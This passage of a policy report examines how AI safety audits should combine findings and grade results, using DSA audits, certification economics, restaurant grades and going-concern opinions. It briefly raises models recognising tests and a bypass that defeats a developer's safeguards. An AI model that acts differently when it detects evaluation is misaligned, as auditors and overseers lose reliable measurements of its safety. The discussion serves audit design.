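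The regulation's introduction says that if a company meets its own benchmarks but the auditor has remarks on them, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". This could apply even when the auditor thinks a benchmark is too lenient. Holznagel argues that the audit must still test compliance with the law, and that the company's benchmarks can help measure compliance but can't define what the law requires. His reading seems better, since otherwise a platform could improve its audit opinion by lowering its benchmarks. But the regulation is ambiguous enough for auditors to take the easier option of concluding "positive with comments".

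The comments can be serious. EY recommended that Google document its risk scores in enough detail for an auditor to reproduce them. This suggests EY could not fully reproduce at least some of them, but it still concluded that Google had complied in all material respects. KPMG reports that negative conclusions on recommendation systems disappeared in the second cycle, yet many platforms still gave too little detail about how they weight the factors that decide what users see.

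Outside reviewers of the platforms' risk reports were less impressed than the auditors. EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, written with the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, found "no meaningful evolution" between the first two sets of reports in how platforms described and addressed threats to civic discourse and elections. Both organisations campaign on these issues, and they reviewed the content of the reports instead of testing legal compliance. Still, a platform can improve its procedures from one year to the next without understanding its risks any better.

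Some auditors did examine the substance. In the first cycle, FTI Consulting wrote that it had "not seen evidence" of robust and effective risk assessments at X, which later changed auditors. In 2026, FTI rejected Pornhub's argument that site-wide age checks would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. An outside benchmark gives an auditor firmer grounds to disagree with a company, and by then the Commission had published guidelines on protecting minors. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies were comparing their own processes with those guidelines.

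In the second audit cycle, Google's services received negative overall opinions for matters that are easy to check, such as missing translations and late replies. They received favourable conclusions on systemic risk, which matters more but is harder to judge. A strict rule for the overall opinion does not make up for lenient conclusions on the most important obligations, because the rule only combines the conclusions it is given.

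### Other ways to combine findings

Suppose Northfield's safety framework contains 40 promises, one of which is to test before release whether each new model can help with biological weapons. The table shows how four rules would treat three years. The pass mark for both scores is 90%, and the weighted score counts the biological-weapons promise as ten ordinary ones.

| Rule | Three late reports | One model released without the biological-weapons test | Twelve minor breaches |
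|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure makes the opinion negative | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| Share of promises kept | Pass (92.5%) | Pass (97.5%) | Fail (70%) |
| Weighted score | Pass (94%) | Fail (80%) | Fail (76%) |
| Veto on the biological-weapons promise | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Under the DSA rule, the overall opinion reliably shows whether there was a failure, but not how many there were or how serious they were, so the attorney general could not tell from it which year was the most dangerous. The rule also gives Northfield little reason to fix eleven of its twelve breaches if it cannot fix the last.

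The plain share falls as small failures accumulate, but it is highest for the year with the untested release. Weights can correct this, though the result may then depend on a choice of weight that nobody can defend precisely. The year with the untested release would score 90.7% and pass if the biological-weapons promise counted as four ordinary promises, but would score 88.6% and fail if it counted as five.

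Scores also let good results offset bad ones, which is a problem when the developer writes the criteria. If Northfield added 60 easy promises to its framework and kept them all, its weighted score for the year with the untested release would rise from 80% to 91%. The DSA rule creates a temptation to promise less instead, because each extra promise is another chance to fail. Illinois auditors could face either problem, since developers there write their own frameworks.

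Under a veto, certain failures always produce an unfavourable opinion, regardless of the other findings. This works well for dangers identified in advance, but it misses serious problems that nobody listed. It also allows any number of minor breaches unless the auditor adds a limit on those too. A veto also depends on auditors being willing to fail the critical items. If the DSA had allowed only the duties on systemic risk to make an overall opinion negative, all five Google services would probably have passed.

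*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* rates a system by its worst stage, which reveals a bad stage that an average would hide. But the overall rating does not show whether one stage is weak or five are. Within each stage, the framework treats all items as equally important so that assessors can use it for many kinds of system.

A weakest-stage rule makes most sense where each part depends on the others. Good monitoring after release cannot make up for a training dataset that left out half the people the system serves. The rule makes less sense for safeguards that back each other up. Suppose Northfield has three filters that each independently miss 10% of dangerous requests, so that together they miss 0.1%. If one filter stops working, the remaining two miss 1%, which is ten times worse but far better than having no filters. The rule would then rate Northfield as if all three had failed.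 But a trick that defeats one filter may also defeat the others, so the auditor would need to test them together before giving Northfield credit for having backups.

Finally, an auditor can publish a profile of the separate conclusions with no overall grade. This avoids weighting the findings arbitrarily and lets each reader look for what matters to them. An insurer might care most about theft of the model weights, while the attorney general might look first for untested releases. KPMG notes that most DSA auditors added a table of conclusions by obligation in the second cycle.

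A profile leaves the hardest judgement to readers, who usually know less than the auditor about how the findings interact. Someone will probably also summarise the profile. Google offered 94% as a fairer account of its five negative opinions, and in Illinois the developer writes the high-level summary of the audit. If Northfield's auditor published only a profile, Northfield could truthfully announce that it had kept 39 of its 40 promises without mentioning the untested model, which readers would have to find in the full report.

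## Pass/fail or several grades

An auditor who gives one overall result must still decide how finely to report it. Northfield's auditor might measure the company's safeguards on a 100-point scale, then publish the score, one of several grades, or only a pass or fail. More grades help readers whose needs differ. But at every boundary between grades, measurement error can put a system on the wrong side, and the company has a reason to press the auditor for one more point.

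### Three readers and four grades

Suppose three companies want to build on Northfield's model. A maker of spelling games needs safeguards that score at least 60, a tutoring service needs 75, and a supplier of chemistry software needs 90. If the auditor reports only whether the model reached 75, the tutoring service learns what it needs to know. But the games maker might reject a model that scored 65, which is good enough for its games, and the chemistry supplier can't tell a 76 from a 95. With cut-offs at 60, 75 and 90, the auditor can report one of four grades, and each company can see whether the model meets its requirement.

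That works if the auditor measures exactly. Suppose instead that the auditor's scores are normally distributed around the true score with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, half the width of the grade from 60 to 75. A system with a true score of 67.5, in the middle of that grade, gets the wrong grade about 32% of the time, because the error exceeds 7.5 points in one direction or the other that often. Systems closer to a boundary are misgraded more often, and the average over the whole grade is about 39%. With a single pass mark at 75, the system at 67.5 would wrongly pass only 16% of the time.

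Nearly all the errors are off by only one grade. The system at 67.5 has only about a one in 700 chance of scoring 90 or more. A one-grade error can still be serious for a reader whose cut-off lies at that boundary. A system with a true score of 85 has about a 25% chance of scoring 90 or more, and the chemistry supplier would then buy safeguards that are too weak for its product.

To keep the error rate in the middle of a grade below 5%, the auditor would need grades about four standard deviations wide. Here that means 30 points, so the whole scale would hold about three grades, which would no longer suit the three customers. The auditor could instead halve the standard deviation by running four times as many tests, provided the errors are independent. Extra tests don't help if they all share a flaw, for example because the model recognises them. The auditor could also publish the score with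 its margin of error and let each customer apply its own cut-off, though customers would then have to understand the margin.

### Why certifiers report less than they know

Economists have proposed several reasons why certifiers measure quality in detail but publish only a coarse grade. The reasons depend on what the certifier wants and whether companies can refuse to take part.

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that sets its rules to maximise its own profit, in a market where sellers know their quality and buyers don't. In a range of such markets, a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard. Almost all sellers pass, and they pay for certification because buyers would assume an uncertified product was among the very worst. The certifier can therefore earn a large share of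 the gains from trade while telling buyers very little. Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

In Lizzeri's model, sellers cannot change the quality of their products. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, let sellers choose it and found that a certifier strengthens sellers' incentive to make good products, although quality is still lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed.

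Coarse grades can also motivate people. *Grading exams* (Dubey and Geanakoplos, 2010) models students who care mainly about their rank in class, and finds that letter grades often make them work harder than exact marks do. A strong student may stay ahead of a weak one on exact marks without much effort, but has to earn an A to stand out from the weak student when only letters are given. AI developers might respond similarly if they care about outranking their rivals, but not if they care only about satisfying a regulator. In that second case, a developer whose safeguards score 76 would have no reason to improve them until a score of 90 came within reach.

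In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) model a certifier that wants only to inform the public and measures quality perfectly. It still does best by withholding some of what it knows, because certification is voluntary and takes the applicant time and trouble. A mediocre company won't apply if the certifier will publish its exact grade, but it may apply for a "pass" that it shares with better companies.

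In one of their examples, companies' true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and applying costs a company the equivalent of 40 points of reputation. The public assumes that a company without a certificate has the average quality of all such companies. If the certifier publishes exact scores and only companies above some level *x* apply, the uncertified average is *x*/2. The company at *x* is indifferent between applying and not applying when *x* − 40 = *x*/2, so *x* is 80 and only the top fifth apply.

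With a pass mark of 50, certified companies average 75 and the rest average 25. The gain of 50 points exceeds the cost, so half of all companies apply. An "honours" scheme does better still by giving a plain pass from 40 to 80 and exact scores above 80.

| Scheme | Companies that apply | Typical error in the public's estimate of quality |
|---|---|---|
| No certification | None | 29 points |
| Exact scores | 20% | 21 points |
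| Pass/fail at 50 | 50% | 14 points |
| Honours | 60% | 10 points |

The result depends heavily on the cost of applying. If applying cost only 10 points, companies above 20 would apply for exact scores, and the typical error would fall to under 3 points, far lower than under pass/fail. In this example, pass/fail beats exact scores only when the cost exceeds about 31 points. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that under their assumptions the best scheme is always either pass/fail or honours. Several letter grades can be best when the public already knows that some companies come from a stronger group than others, because a middling grade may be worth the cost to a company with a poor reputation.

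This argument applies only when companies can choose whether to be graded. Harbaugh and Rasmusen looked at environmental labels in developed countries and found that only 5 of 174 voluntary labels gave exact scores or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, but the mandatory EnergyGuide label on large appliances gives the expected energy cost. Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to consider replacing that figure with stars, but the commission's tests found that consumers learned most from the exact cost.

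Large developers in Illinois can't refuse an audit, so their reluctance to have a mediocre score published is no reason to use fewer grades. That reluctance is a better reason under California's voluntary framework, and for smaller developers anywhere who might volunteer for an audit if they could receive a pass without a grade.

### Hidden rejections

Voluntary schemes have a further problem when companies can try a demanding certifier, fail privately, then go to an easier one. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, modelled sellers who don't know their own quality and choose between a top-tier certifier, which passes only high quality, and a second-tier one, which also passes low quality.

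Suppose half of all products are high quality and worth 100 to buyers, and the other half are worth 40. A seller who fails at the top tier loses a tenth of the later sale price through delay. If everyone goes straight to the second tier, its certificate indicates average quality and buyers pay 70. But a single seller can then do better by trying the top tier first and hiding any rejection, which yields an average of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 70 = 81.5.

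Once every seller does this, buyers work out that second-tier products are rejects and pay only 40 for them. Sellers now average 68, less than the 70 they would all have received by going straight to the second tier. No seller can get 70 by going straight there alone, because buyers would assume that any product with a second-tier certificate was a reject.

If the law made certifiers publish rejections, trying the top tier first would be worth only 68, and sellers could go back to the second tier and receive 70. Sellers would gain, but buyers would know less about quality because every product would have the same tier of certificate. When sellers can hide rejections, buyers can tell good products from poor ones by the tier. Farhi and colleagues therefore conclude that publishing rejections never hurts sellers as a group but may help or hurt buyers. They assume that buyers draw the right inference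 from a low-tier certificate, though, and the case for publishing rejections is stronger if real buyers are naive.

A single certifier that reports a product's grade can remove the stigma, because a low grade from it does not imply an earlier failure elsewhere. In this example, sellers would prefer such a certifier to the two-step route if the finer grading cost them less than 2. This favours one AI audit with several possible grades over separate "basic" and "advanced" badges that a developer could apply for in turn.

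### Restaurant hygiene grades

Restaurants provide the best-known evidence on public grades. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display an A, B or C from their hygiene inspection. The rule at first covered only the areas the county governed directly, but most large cities in the county soon adopted it. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illness.

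For the last finding, they compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, using other digestive illnesses as a second comparison. Admissions for food-related illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles in 1998 and rose by 3.2% elsewhere in the state. They estimated that grading had cut these admissions by about 20%, and officials in many other places cited that figure when proposing their own grades.

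The estimate has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2018), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began, apparently because of contamination at one large egg ranch. Illness was already falling by the time grading started. In 1998 the reported salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

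Ho and colleagues also ran the original statistical model as if the other southern counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had, but they still got an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles. In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) confirmed that the decline in Los Angeles was pronounced compared with central and northern California but not statistically significant compared with the rest of the south. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but the neighbours would have to have benefited about as much as Los Angeles itself, and the end of the outbreak is a simpler explanation.

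Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers, so grades may still have changed behaviour. But the original study compared grades with no grades, so even a real health effect would not show that three letter grades work better than a pass mark or a published score.

*Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012), which analysed more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, provides evidence on where to put the boundaries. In San Diego, where a restaurant needs 90 points out of 100 for an A, 8,933 of 8,941 graded restaurants had an A, eight had a B and none had a C. Among all the establishments that inspectors scored, 703 had exactly 90 points and only two had 89.

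Some restaurants may have cleaned up just enough to reach 90, and those that fell short could pay for a new inspection. Inspectors also had discretion over which faults to record and how many points to deduct, and one told a reporter that when a restaurant scored 89, he usually gave a warning instead of a B. San Diego restaurants do not choose their inspectors, so scores can bunch at a boundary even without the pressure created when clients choose their auditors. Makofske (2020) points out in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption* that letter grades create a much stronger incentive than published scores to manipulate results just below a boundary.

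San Diego's underlying scores were more informative than its grades. A restaurant that scored 95 or more had an 80% chance of scoring at least 95 at the next inspection, compared with 47% for one that scored below 95. Both groups got an A, so customers couldn't see this difference. They learned about as little from the grades as readers learn from the overall opinions under the Digital Services Act, which are nearly all negative. A grade boundary at 95 would have given customers more information, at least until restaurants and inspectors adjusted to it.

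New York's grades, by contrast, varied widely, but a restaurant's score in one year predicted little about its later cleanliness. Ho suggests that the city's more complicated inspection criteria made inspectors less consistent. Grading there produced no discernible fall in foodborne illness, and it drew inspectors away from the most hazardous restaurants to settle disputes over grades. An AI auditor with few qualified staff could similarly lose time if developers contested every borderline result.

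The same letter grade can also mean different things in different places. According to NBC 7 San Diego, 96.4% of grades in Los Angeles County were As, compared with 57.5% in Santa Clara County. But inspectors typically deduct four points for a major violation in Los Angeles and eight in Santa Clara, so the higher share of As doesn't mean that Los Angeles has cleaner kitchens. A customer comparing two AI developers would face the same problem if the developers' auditors used the same grades but deducted different amounts for the same failing.

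### School report cards in England

Until September 2024, England's school inspectorate, Ofsted, gave each state school one of four overall grades: outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. In November 2022, its inspectors judged Caversham Primary School in Reading good in most areas but inadequate in leadership because of failings in safeguarding. The school's overall grade dropped from outstanding to inadequate. The headteacher, Ruth Perry, took her own life while waiting for Ofsted to publish the report. A coroner later found that the inspection had contributed to her death.

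The government then abolished the overall grade, and in November 2025 Ofsted introduced report cards. Inspectors now separately grade areas such as achievement, inclusion, and attendance and behaviour on a five-point scale from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional". They judge safeguarding as met or not met. Parents can therefore see when a school teaches well but has failed on safeguarding, which they could not tell from the single grade "inadequate".

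England removed the overall grade and made the scale for each area finer, so inspectors have more grade boundaries to defend. Before the launch, Sinéad Mc Brearty of the charity Education Support warned in an independent assessment commissioned by Ofsted that the new framework did not reduce the pressure on school leaders to get a good result. Her warning was a judgement about the design, not a measurement of its effects. Researchers will find those effects hard to isolate because Ofsted changed its inspection methods at the same time as its grades.

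### Common Criteria and ISO/IEC 42001

The best-known scale in computer security grades how closely the evaluator examines a product. It is part of Common Criteria, an international standard under which a laboratory checks a product, such as an operating system, against a document called a security target. The developer usually writes this document, which lists the product's security claims and the conditions under which they should hold. The scale has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). At EAL1 the laboratory mainly tests whether the functions work as described, and at EAL7 the developer must also supply a formal, mathematical verification of the design.

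A higher level means that the laboratory examined the product's claims more rigorously, not that the product is more secure. A product with modest claims can reach EAL4 while one with much more demanding claims reaches only EAL2. Windows 2000 achieved EAL4 in 2002, but the evaluation assumed a well-managed and largely cooperative group of users. The next year, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and related systems. The evaluation had not covered protection against hostile strangers on an open network, but a buyer who saw only "EAL4" could easily have thought it had.

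The AI Assurance Levels are easy to misread in the same way, because they also grade how thorough the audit is. Common Criteria at least has a simple verdict, since a product gets a certificate only if it meets its security target.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, including how it assesses risk and assigns responsibility. Companies can be certified against it, and the public result is pass or fail. Under the general rules for certifying management systems, assessors also grade each fault they find as a major or minor nonconformity. A fault is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. Several minor faults under the same requirement can amount to a major one if they reveal a systemic failure. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company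 has corrected every major fault, but it need only accept the company's plan for correcting minor ones.

These rules encourage repairs and avoid the Digital Services Act's problem, where one small fault can spoil the whole result. But the certificate doesn't distinguish a company with no faults from one with eleven minor ones, or from one that had a major fault until last month. Northfield could release a model untested, fix its release procedure and then receive the same certificate as a company that had never broken its own rules. An auditor giving a qualified opinion on the whole year would have to disclose the release. The certificate also covers how Northfield manages its models, and doesn't establish that any of them is safe.

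### Measurements without a verdict

New York City tried publishing measurements without any grade. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year and to publish a summary. The main figure is the impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75.

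The law sets no pass mark. A reader can compare the 0.75 with the 0.8 that American federal agencies have long used as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination, but the auditor does not have to say whether the tool is acceptable. This avoids arbitrary boundaries and gives researchers figures they can compare across employers. The figures are much less useful to a job applicant, who may not know whether 0.75 is bad or whether the auditor had enough data to measure it well.

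Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job-seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, which the law also requires. These numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with a poor ratio could decide that its tool falls outside the law and publish nothing, and an outsider could not tell it apart from an employer with no tool.

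The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department also relied largely on complaints, which are a poor way to find violations because applicants seldom know that a tool has screened them.

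The law required exact reporting, but in practice participation was close to voluntary. Harbaugh and Rasmusen would expect companies with mediocre results to stay away under those conditions, although weak enforcement and the law's narrow scope may explain the silence just as well. Illinois will have less trouble identifying who must publish, because few companies meet its thresholds for computing power and revenue. If its auditors published detailed measurements of a developer's safeguards, the attorney general would still have to decide what level was good enough.

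## How decision-makers respond to audit opinions

An audit opinion is useful to readers only if it can change what they do. Suppose 100 of 2,000 AI systems (5%) have a serious deficiency, and auditors give clean opinions to 95% of the sound systems and 40% of the deficient ones. They then give clean opinions to 1,805 sound systems and 40 deficient ones, so about 2% of the systems with a clean opinion are deficient (40 ÷ 1,845). They give unfavourable opinions to the other 95 sound systems and 60 deficient ones, so about 39% of that group is deficient (60 ÷ 155).

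Whether either opinion changes a decision depends on what the reader stands to gain or lose. Suppose three companies would each gain $1 million from using a sound system but lose different amounts from using a deficient one.

| Loss from a deficient system | Highest risk the company would accept | No opinion (5% risk) | Clean opinion (2%) | Unfavourable opinion (39%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | Buys | Buys | Buys |
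| $9 million | 10% | Buys | Buys | Refuses |
| $99 million | 1% | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Only the second company benefits from the audit, which raises its average gain from $500,000 to about $720,000 per system considered. The first buys whatever the opinion, and the third never buys. A more thorough auditor, who cleared only 10% of deficient systems, could help the third company, because a clean opinion would then leave a risk of about 0.6%.

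The calculation also assumes that readers have no other information. A customer who has already read about a system's failures in the news will learn less from an unfavourable opinion. Researchers who study financial audits face the same difficulty, because companies that receive unfavourable opinions are usually already in visible trouble.

### Investors

Most of this research concerns going-concern opinions, in which the auditor reports serious doubt that a company can stay in business. Listed companies in the United States rarely publish qualified or adverse opinions on their accounts, because the Securities and Exchange Commission generally does not accept them. A going-concern warning is therefore the worst news investors in these companies normally get from an opinion on the accounts.

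Researchers usually measure investors' response with abnormal returns, the change in a share's price beyond what the wider market would explain. Menon and Williams (2010), in *Investor Reaction to Going Concern Audit Reports*, used a much larger sample than earlier studies and found negative abnormal returns when companies disclosed a going concern warning. Prices fell further if the auditor cited trouble obtaining finance, or if the warning itself breached a loan agreement. They detected no reaction among companies with few institutional shareholders, such as pension funds, so the response seems to come mainly from professional investors.

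The price could still have fallen because of other bad news the company published at the same time. To separate the warning's effect from that of other news, Kaplan, Mowchan and Weisbrod (2014, *Does Institutional Investor Behavior Influence the Market Reaction*) compared companies that received a first warning with similarly distressed companies that did not. The warned companies had worse abnormal returns when they filed their annual reports.

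Companies with similar accounts can have very different prospects. In *Measuring the market response to going concern modifications*, Myers, Shipman and colleagues (2018) took companies that had received going concern warnings from their auditors and matched them with companies that had not, based on profitability, debt and measures of distress. About 9.0% of the warned companies went bankrupt, against 0.5% of their matches. The researchers concluded that they could not find a suitable comparison group among companies without warnings.

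One study compared companies that had received audit warnings with each other. Most published the warning together with their annual earnings, but some announced earnings first and disclosed the warning later. Share prices fell sharply around the earnings announcements. When the warning came out separately, the further reaction was statistically weak and much smaller than earlier research had suggested.

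Companies do not choose at random when to announce earnings. Among newly warned companies that changed their usual timing, 86.1% moved from announcing earnings early to announcing them with the audit report. But the companies that announced early and those that announced with the audit report had similar earnings surprises and later bankruptcy rates, which makes the comparison more credible. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt the larger estimates.

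The audits may still have mattered. American rules require managers to disclose the financial difficulties behind a going-concern warning, so an auditor's private insistence may have led to some of the disclosures that investors responded to. A study that measures only the reaction to the published opinion would miss this effect.

A change in Canadian auditing standards required auditors to draw attention in their reports to going-concern uncertainty that companies already disclosed in their accounts. *Investor reaction to auditors' going concern emphasis of matter* (2019) classified the wording of the companies' disclosures as severe or weak. Before the change, investors reacted to severe wording but not to weak. After it, the auditor's paragraph produced an additional fall in share price only where the company's wording was weak. A plain statement from an auditor of an AI system may likewise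 matter most when the developer has described a serious problem vaguely.

Professional investors also act before the auditor publishes an opinion. *Anticipation and Reaction to Going Concern Modified Audit Opinions by Sophisticated Investors* (Geiger and Kumas, 2018) used a database of trades by American institutions and found that they sold more shares than they bought from about six months before a first warning until three months after it. Companies whose auditors gave several reasons for doubt saw heavier selling, but only once the opinion was public, which suggests that investors read the reasons as well as the conclusion. *Does the market know?* found that returns in the 30 days before the warning were 9.98% worse for warned companies than for matched distressed ones.

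Other investors may react too slowly. *The going-concern market anomaly*, by Kausar, Taffler and Tan, covered 1993 to 2005 and found that American companies' shares fell by a further 14% in the year after a first warning. *In denial?*, by Taffler, Lu and Kausar (2004), found that warned British companies underperformed by 24% to 31% over the following calendar year, depending on the benchmark. But the American decline can disappear when researchers match companies on the financial risks that auditors consider, so it is weak evidence that investors ignored the warnings.

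### Lenders

Lenders have more ways to respond than shareholders do. They can raise the interest rate, demand collateral or lend less. Chen, He and colleagues, in *The information role of audit opinions in debt contracting*, studied private loans to companies that had received modified opinions, which they define to include opinions with explanatory paragraphs. Loans in the year after such an opinion cost an average of 17 basis points (0.17 percentage points) more than loans in the year after a clean one.

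The average combines types of opinion that had very different effects. A paragraph about a change in accounting method had no effect, while a going-concern opinion added 107 basis points to the interest rate, or $107,000 a year on a $10 million loan. Lenders evidently looked at why the auditor had modified the opinion, and would have lost useful information if every modification had carried the same label.

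Companies usually receive a warning in a bad year, when lenders would charge more anyway, so 107 basis points probably overstates what the auditor's words alone cost the borrower. Still, lenders seem to learn something more about credit risk from the opinion, even though they can question the borrower privately.

In China, companies with qualified or adverse opinions also pay higher interest and have less long-term debt. But Indonesian lenders do not seem to adjust loan size or collateral for modified opinions, perhaps because they rely more on personal relationships with borrowers. The effect of an opinion can therefore depend on what else its readers know.

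### How often going-concern warnings are right

Researchers count an audit opinion as wrong if the company survives after a going-concern warning or fails without one. Geiger, Gold and Wallage (2021), in *Auditing Going Concern Uncertainty*, use this classification but point out that neither case is necessarily the auditor's mistake, because auditing standards have never required auditors to predict whether a company will survive.

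Both error rates are high when going-concern warnings are judged by whether the company later went bankrupt. Roughly 40% to 50% of American companies that went bankrupt had received no warning in their previous audit report, according to a research review by Carson, Fargher and colleagues (2013), *Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty*. Some 80% to 90% of warned companies did not fail within the next year. In the sample that Myers and colleagues studied, about 91% of warned companies avoided bankruptcy.

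The warnings can still be informative. Suppose auditors issue warnings about 1,000 of 10,000 companies, and 9% of those 1,000, or 90, go bankrupt. If auditors miss half of all bankruptcies, another 90 occur among the 9,000 companies without a warning, a rate of 1%. A company with a warning is then nine times as likely to go bankrupt as one without, even though it will probably survive.

Much of the information in going concern opinions is also available elsewhere. In *Do going concern opinions provide incremental information to predict corporate defaults?*, Gutiérrez, Krupa and colleagues used data from 1996 to 2015 and found that the opinions alone predicted defaults about as well as a model based on financial ratios, though the two methods did not flag exactly the same companies. Adding the opinions to a model with ratios and market data increased the number of correctly predicted defaults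 by 4.4%, apparently without adding false alarms. The gain was modest, but that model already drew on decades of standardised accounts and continuous market prices. Readers of AI audits have no comparable data, so an equally accurate opinion could be more informative to them.

The two errors also have different consequences for the auditor. If a company fails without a warning, the auditor may face lawsuits and damage to its reputation. If a company survives after a warning, it is significantly more likely to change auditors. Northfield's auditor would face a similar choice if it doubted a safeguard that had not yet failed, but the public would bear most of the harm if the auditor stayed silent.

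### The self-fulfilling prophecy

A going-concern warning might help cause the failure it describes. Suppliers could demand cash, customers could leave and banks could refuse to renew loans. The findings on loan agreements and interest rates make this plausible, because a company that is short of money may not survive a breach of its loan terms or a large rise in borrowing costs.

If warnings themselves make companies more likely to fail, they will look more accurate than they are. Suppose a group of companies has a 7% chance of failing, and publishing warnings raises it to 9%. An observer who sees only the 9% would credit the auditors with foreseeing all of it, although the warnings caused two percentage points. For the same reason, the large gap in bankruptcy rates between warned companies and their matches does not by itself show how much the auditors knew.

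*Going-concern judgments* tested in a laboratory how people respond to the danger that an auditor's warning will help cause the failure it predicts. Participants played auditors, who forecast whether a business would survive, and clients, who could switch auditors to avoid a warning. When the game included this self-fulfilling effect, auditors gave fewer warnings and clients switched more often. The experiment shows that belief in the effect can suppress warnings, but it cannot show how often warnings cause failures in practice, because the experimenters built the effect into the game.

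Studies of actual companies disagree on whether an auditor's going-concern warning makes a company more likely to fail. Vanstraelen (2003) found evidence of this effect in Belgium, while American researchers have generally found little. The effect is hard to measure mainly because auditors warn companies they already expect to be in trouble, and a randomized trial is unlikely. The warnings probably have some effect on fragile companies, but its size is uncertain.

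An auditor's warning about an AI system could also prevent the failure it describes. If Northfield's auditor reports that a bypass defeats every safeguard and Northfield closes it the next day, the report was not a false alarm just because no attack followed. But if the auditor publishes enough detail for others to use the bypass before Northfield closes it, the report could cause an attack. The auditor can reduce this risk by telling Northfield first and withholding the technical details, while still telling the public that the safeguards failed.

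### Key and critical audit matters

Auditors began to include paragraphs on key (or critical) audit matters partly because readers complained that clean opinions all looked alike. Experiments suggest that readers notice these paragraphs, but stock market evidence suggests that investors learn little new from them.

In *Do Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs in the Audit Report Change Nonprofessional Investors' Decision to Invest?*, Christensen, Glover and Wolfe (2014) gave investors information about a company whose accounts relied on uncertain estimates. Investors who read about the uncertainty in the auditor's paragraph were more likely to stop considering the investment than those who read the same information in management's footnotes. The effect weakened when the auditor also explained how the audit had resolved the matter.

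These paragraphs can draw readers' attention away from other information. Sirois, Bédard and Bera (2018) tracked readers' eye movements for *The Informational Value of Key Audit Matters in the Auditor's Report*. Readers found the related disclosures faster and spent more time on them, but when the auditor listed several matters, they gave less attention to the rest of the accounts. If an auditor highlighted Northfield's biological-weapons tests, customers might be less likely to notice a problem with the security of its model weights.

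British auditors of large listed companies began describing such risks in 2013, which gave researchers real reports to study. In *Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?* (2022), Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson found no evidence that the added paragraphs gave investors new information. Investors already knew about most of the risks from earnings announcements, earlier annual reports and other sources. The result fits the laboratory findings reasonably well, because participants in an experiment have only the information the experimenter gives them.

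Repetition is another likely reason for the weak response. Auditors tend to choose the same topics, such as revenue and goodwill, and a company's difficult estimates often stay the same from year to year. A repeated paragraph may still be accurate and useful to new readers, but regular readers will probably skip it. Auditors of AI systems could limit this by stating what has changed since the last audit, such as a new test or a safeguard that no longer works.

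Critics also worry that auditors use these paragraphs to protect themselves. In an experiment reported in *The Forewarning Effect of Critical Audit Matter Disclosures Involving Measurement Uncertainty* (2020), Kachelmeier, Rimkus and colleagues found that readers had less confidence in the part of the accounts the auditor had flagged, and held the auditor less responsible if that part later proved wrong. In *Risk Disclosure Preceding Negative Outcomes* (2016), Brasel, Doxey and colleagues found a similar effect among mock jurors when the error would otherwise have been hard to foresee.

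Gimbar, Hansen and Ozlanski (2016) found, however, that critical audit matters could make jurors more likely to blame the auditor when the accounting rules were precise. Their study, *The Effects of Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs and Accounting Standard Precision on Auditor Liability*, suggests that jurors may expect an auditor who identified a risk to have dealt with it properly.

Decision-makers can be right to have less confidence in a flagged area, since the auditor flagged it because it was uncertain. Flagging becomes a problem if the auditor warns about an issue instead of investigating it. Northfield's auditor could write that models sometimes recognise tests, do nothing to check whether Northfield's models did, and point to that sentence after an accident. Requiring the auditor to describe what it did about each flagged matter, and what doubt remained, would make this harder.

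### The expectation gap

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors deliver. Going-concern opinions are a clear example. When a company collapses soon after a clean audit, many people ask why the auditor didn't predict it, although Geiger and colleagues note that predicting a collapse was never the auditor's duty.

*An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (Porter, 1993) divides the gap into three parts by cause. Some expectations are unreasonable because no audit could meet them at an acceptable cost. Others are reasonable, but the standards do not require the work needed to meet them. Auditors may also fail to do what the standards require.

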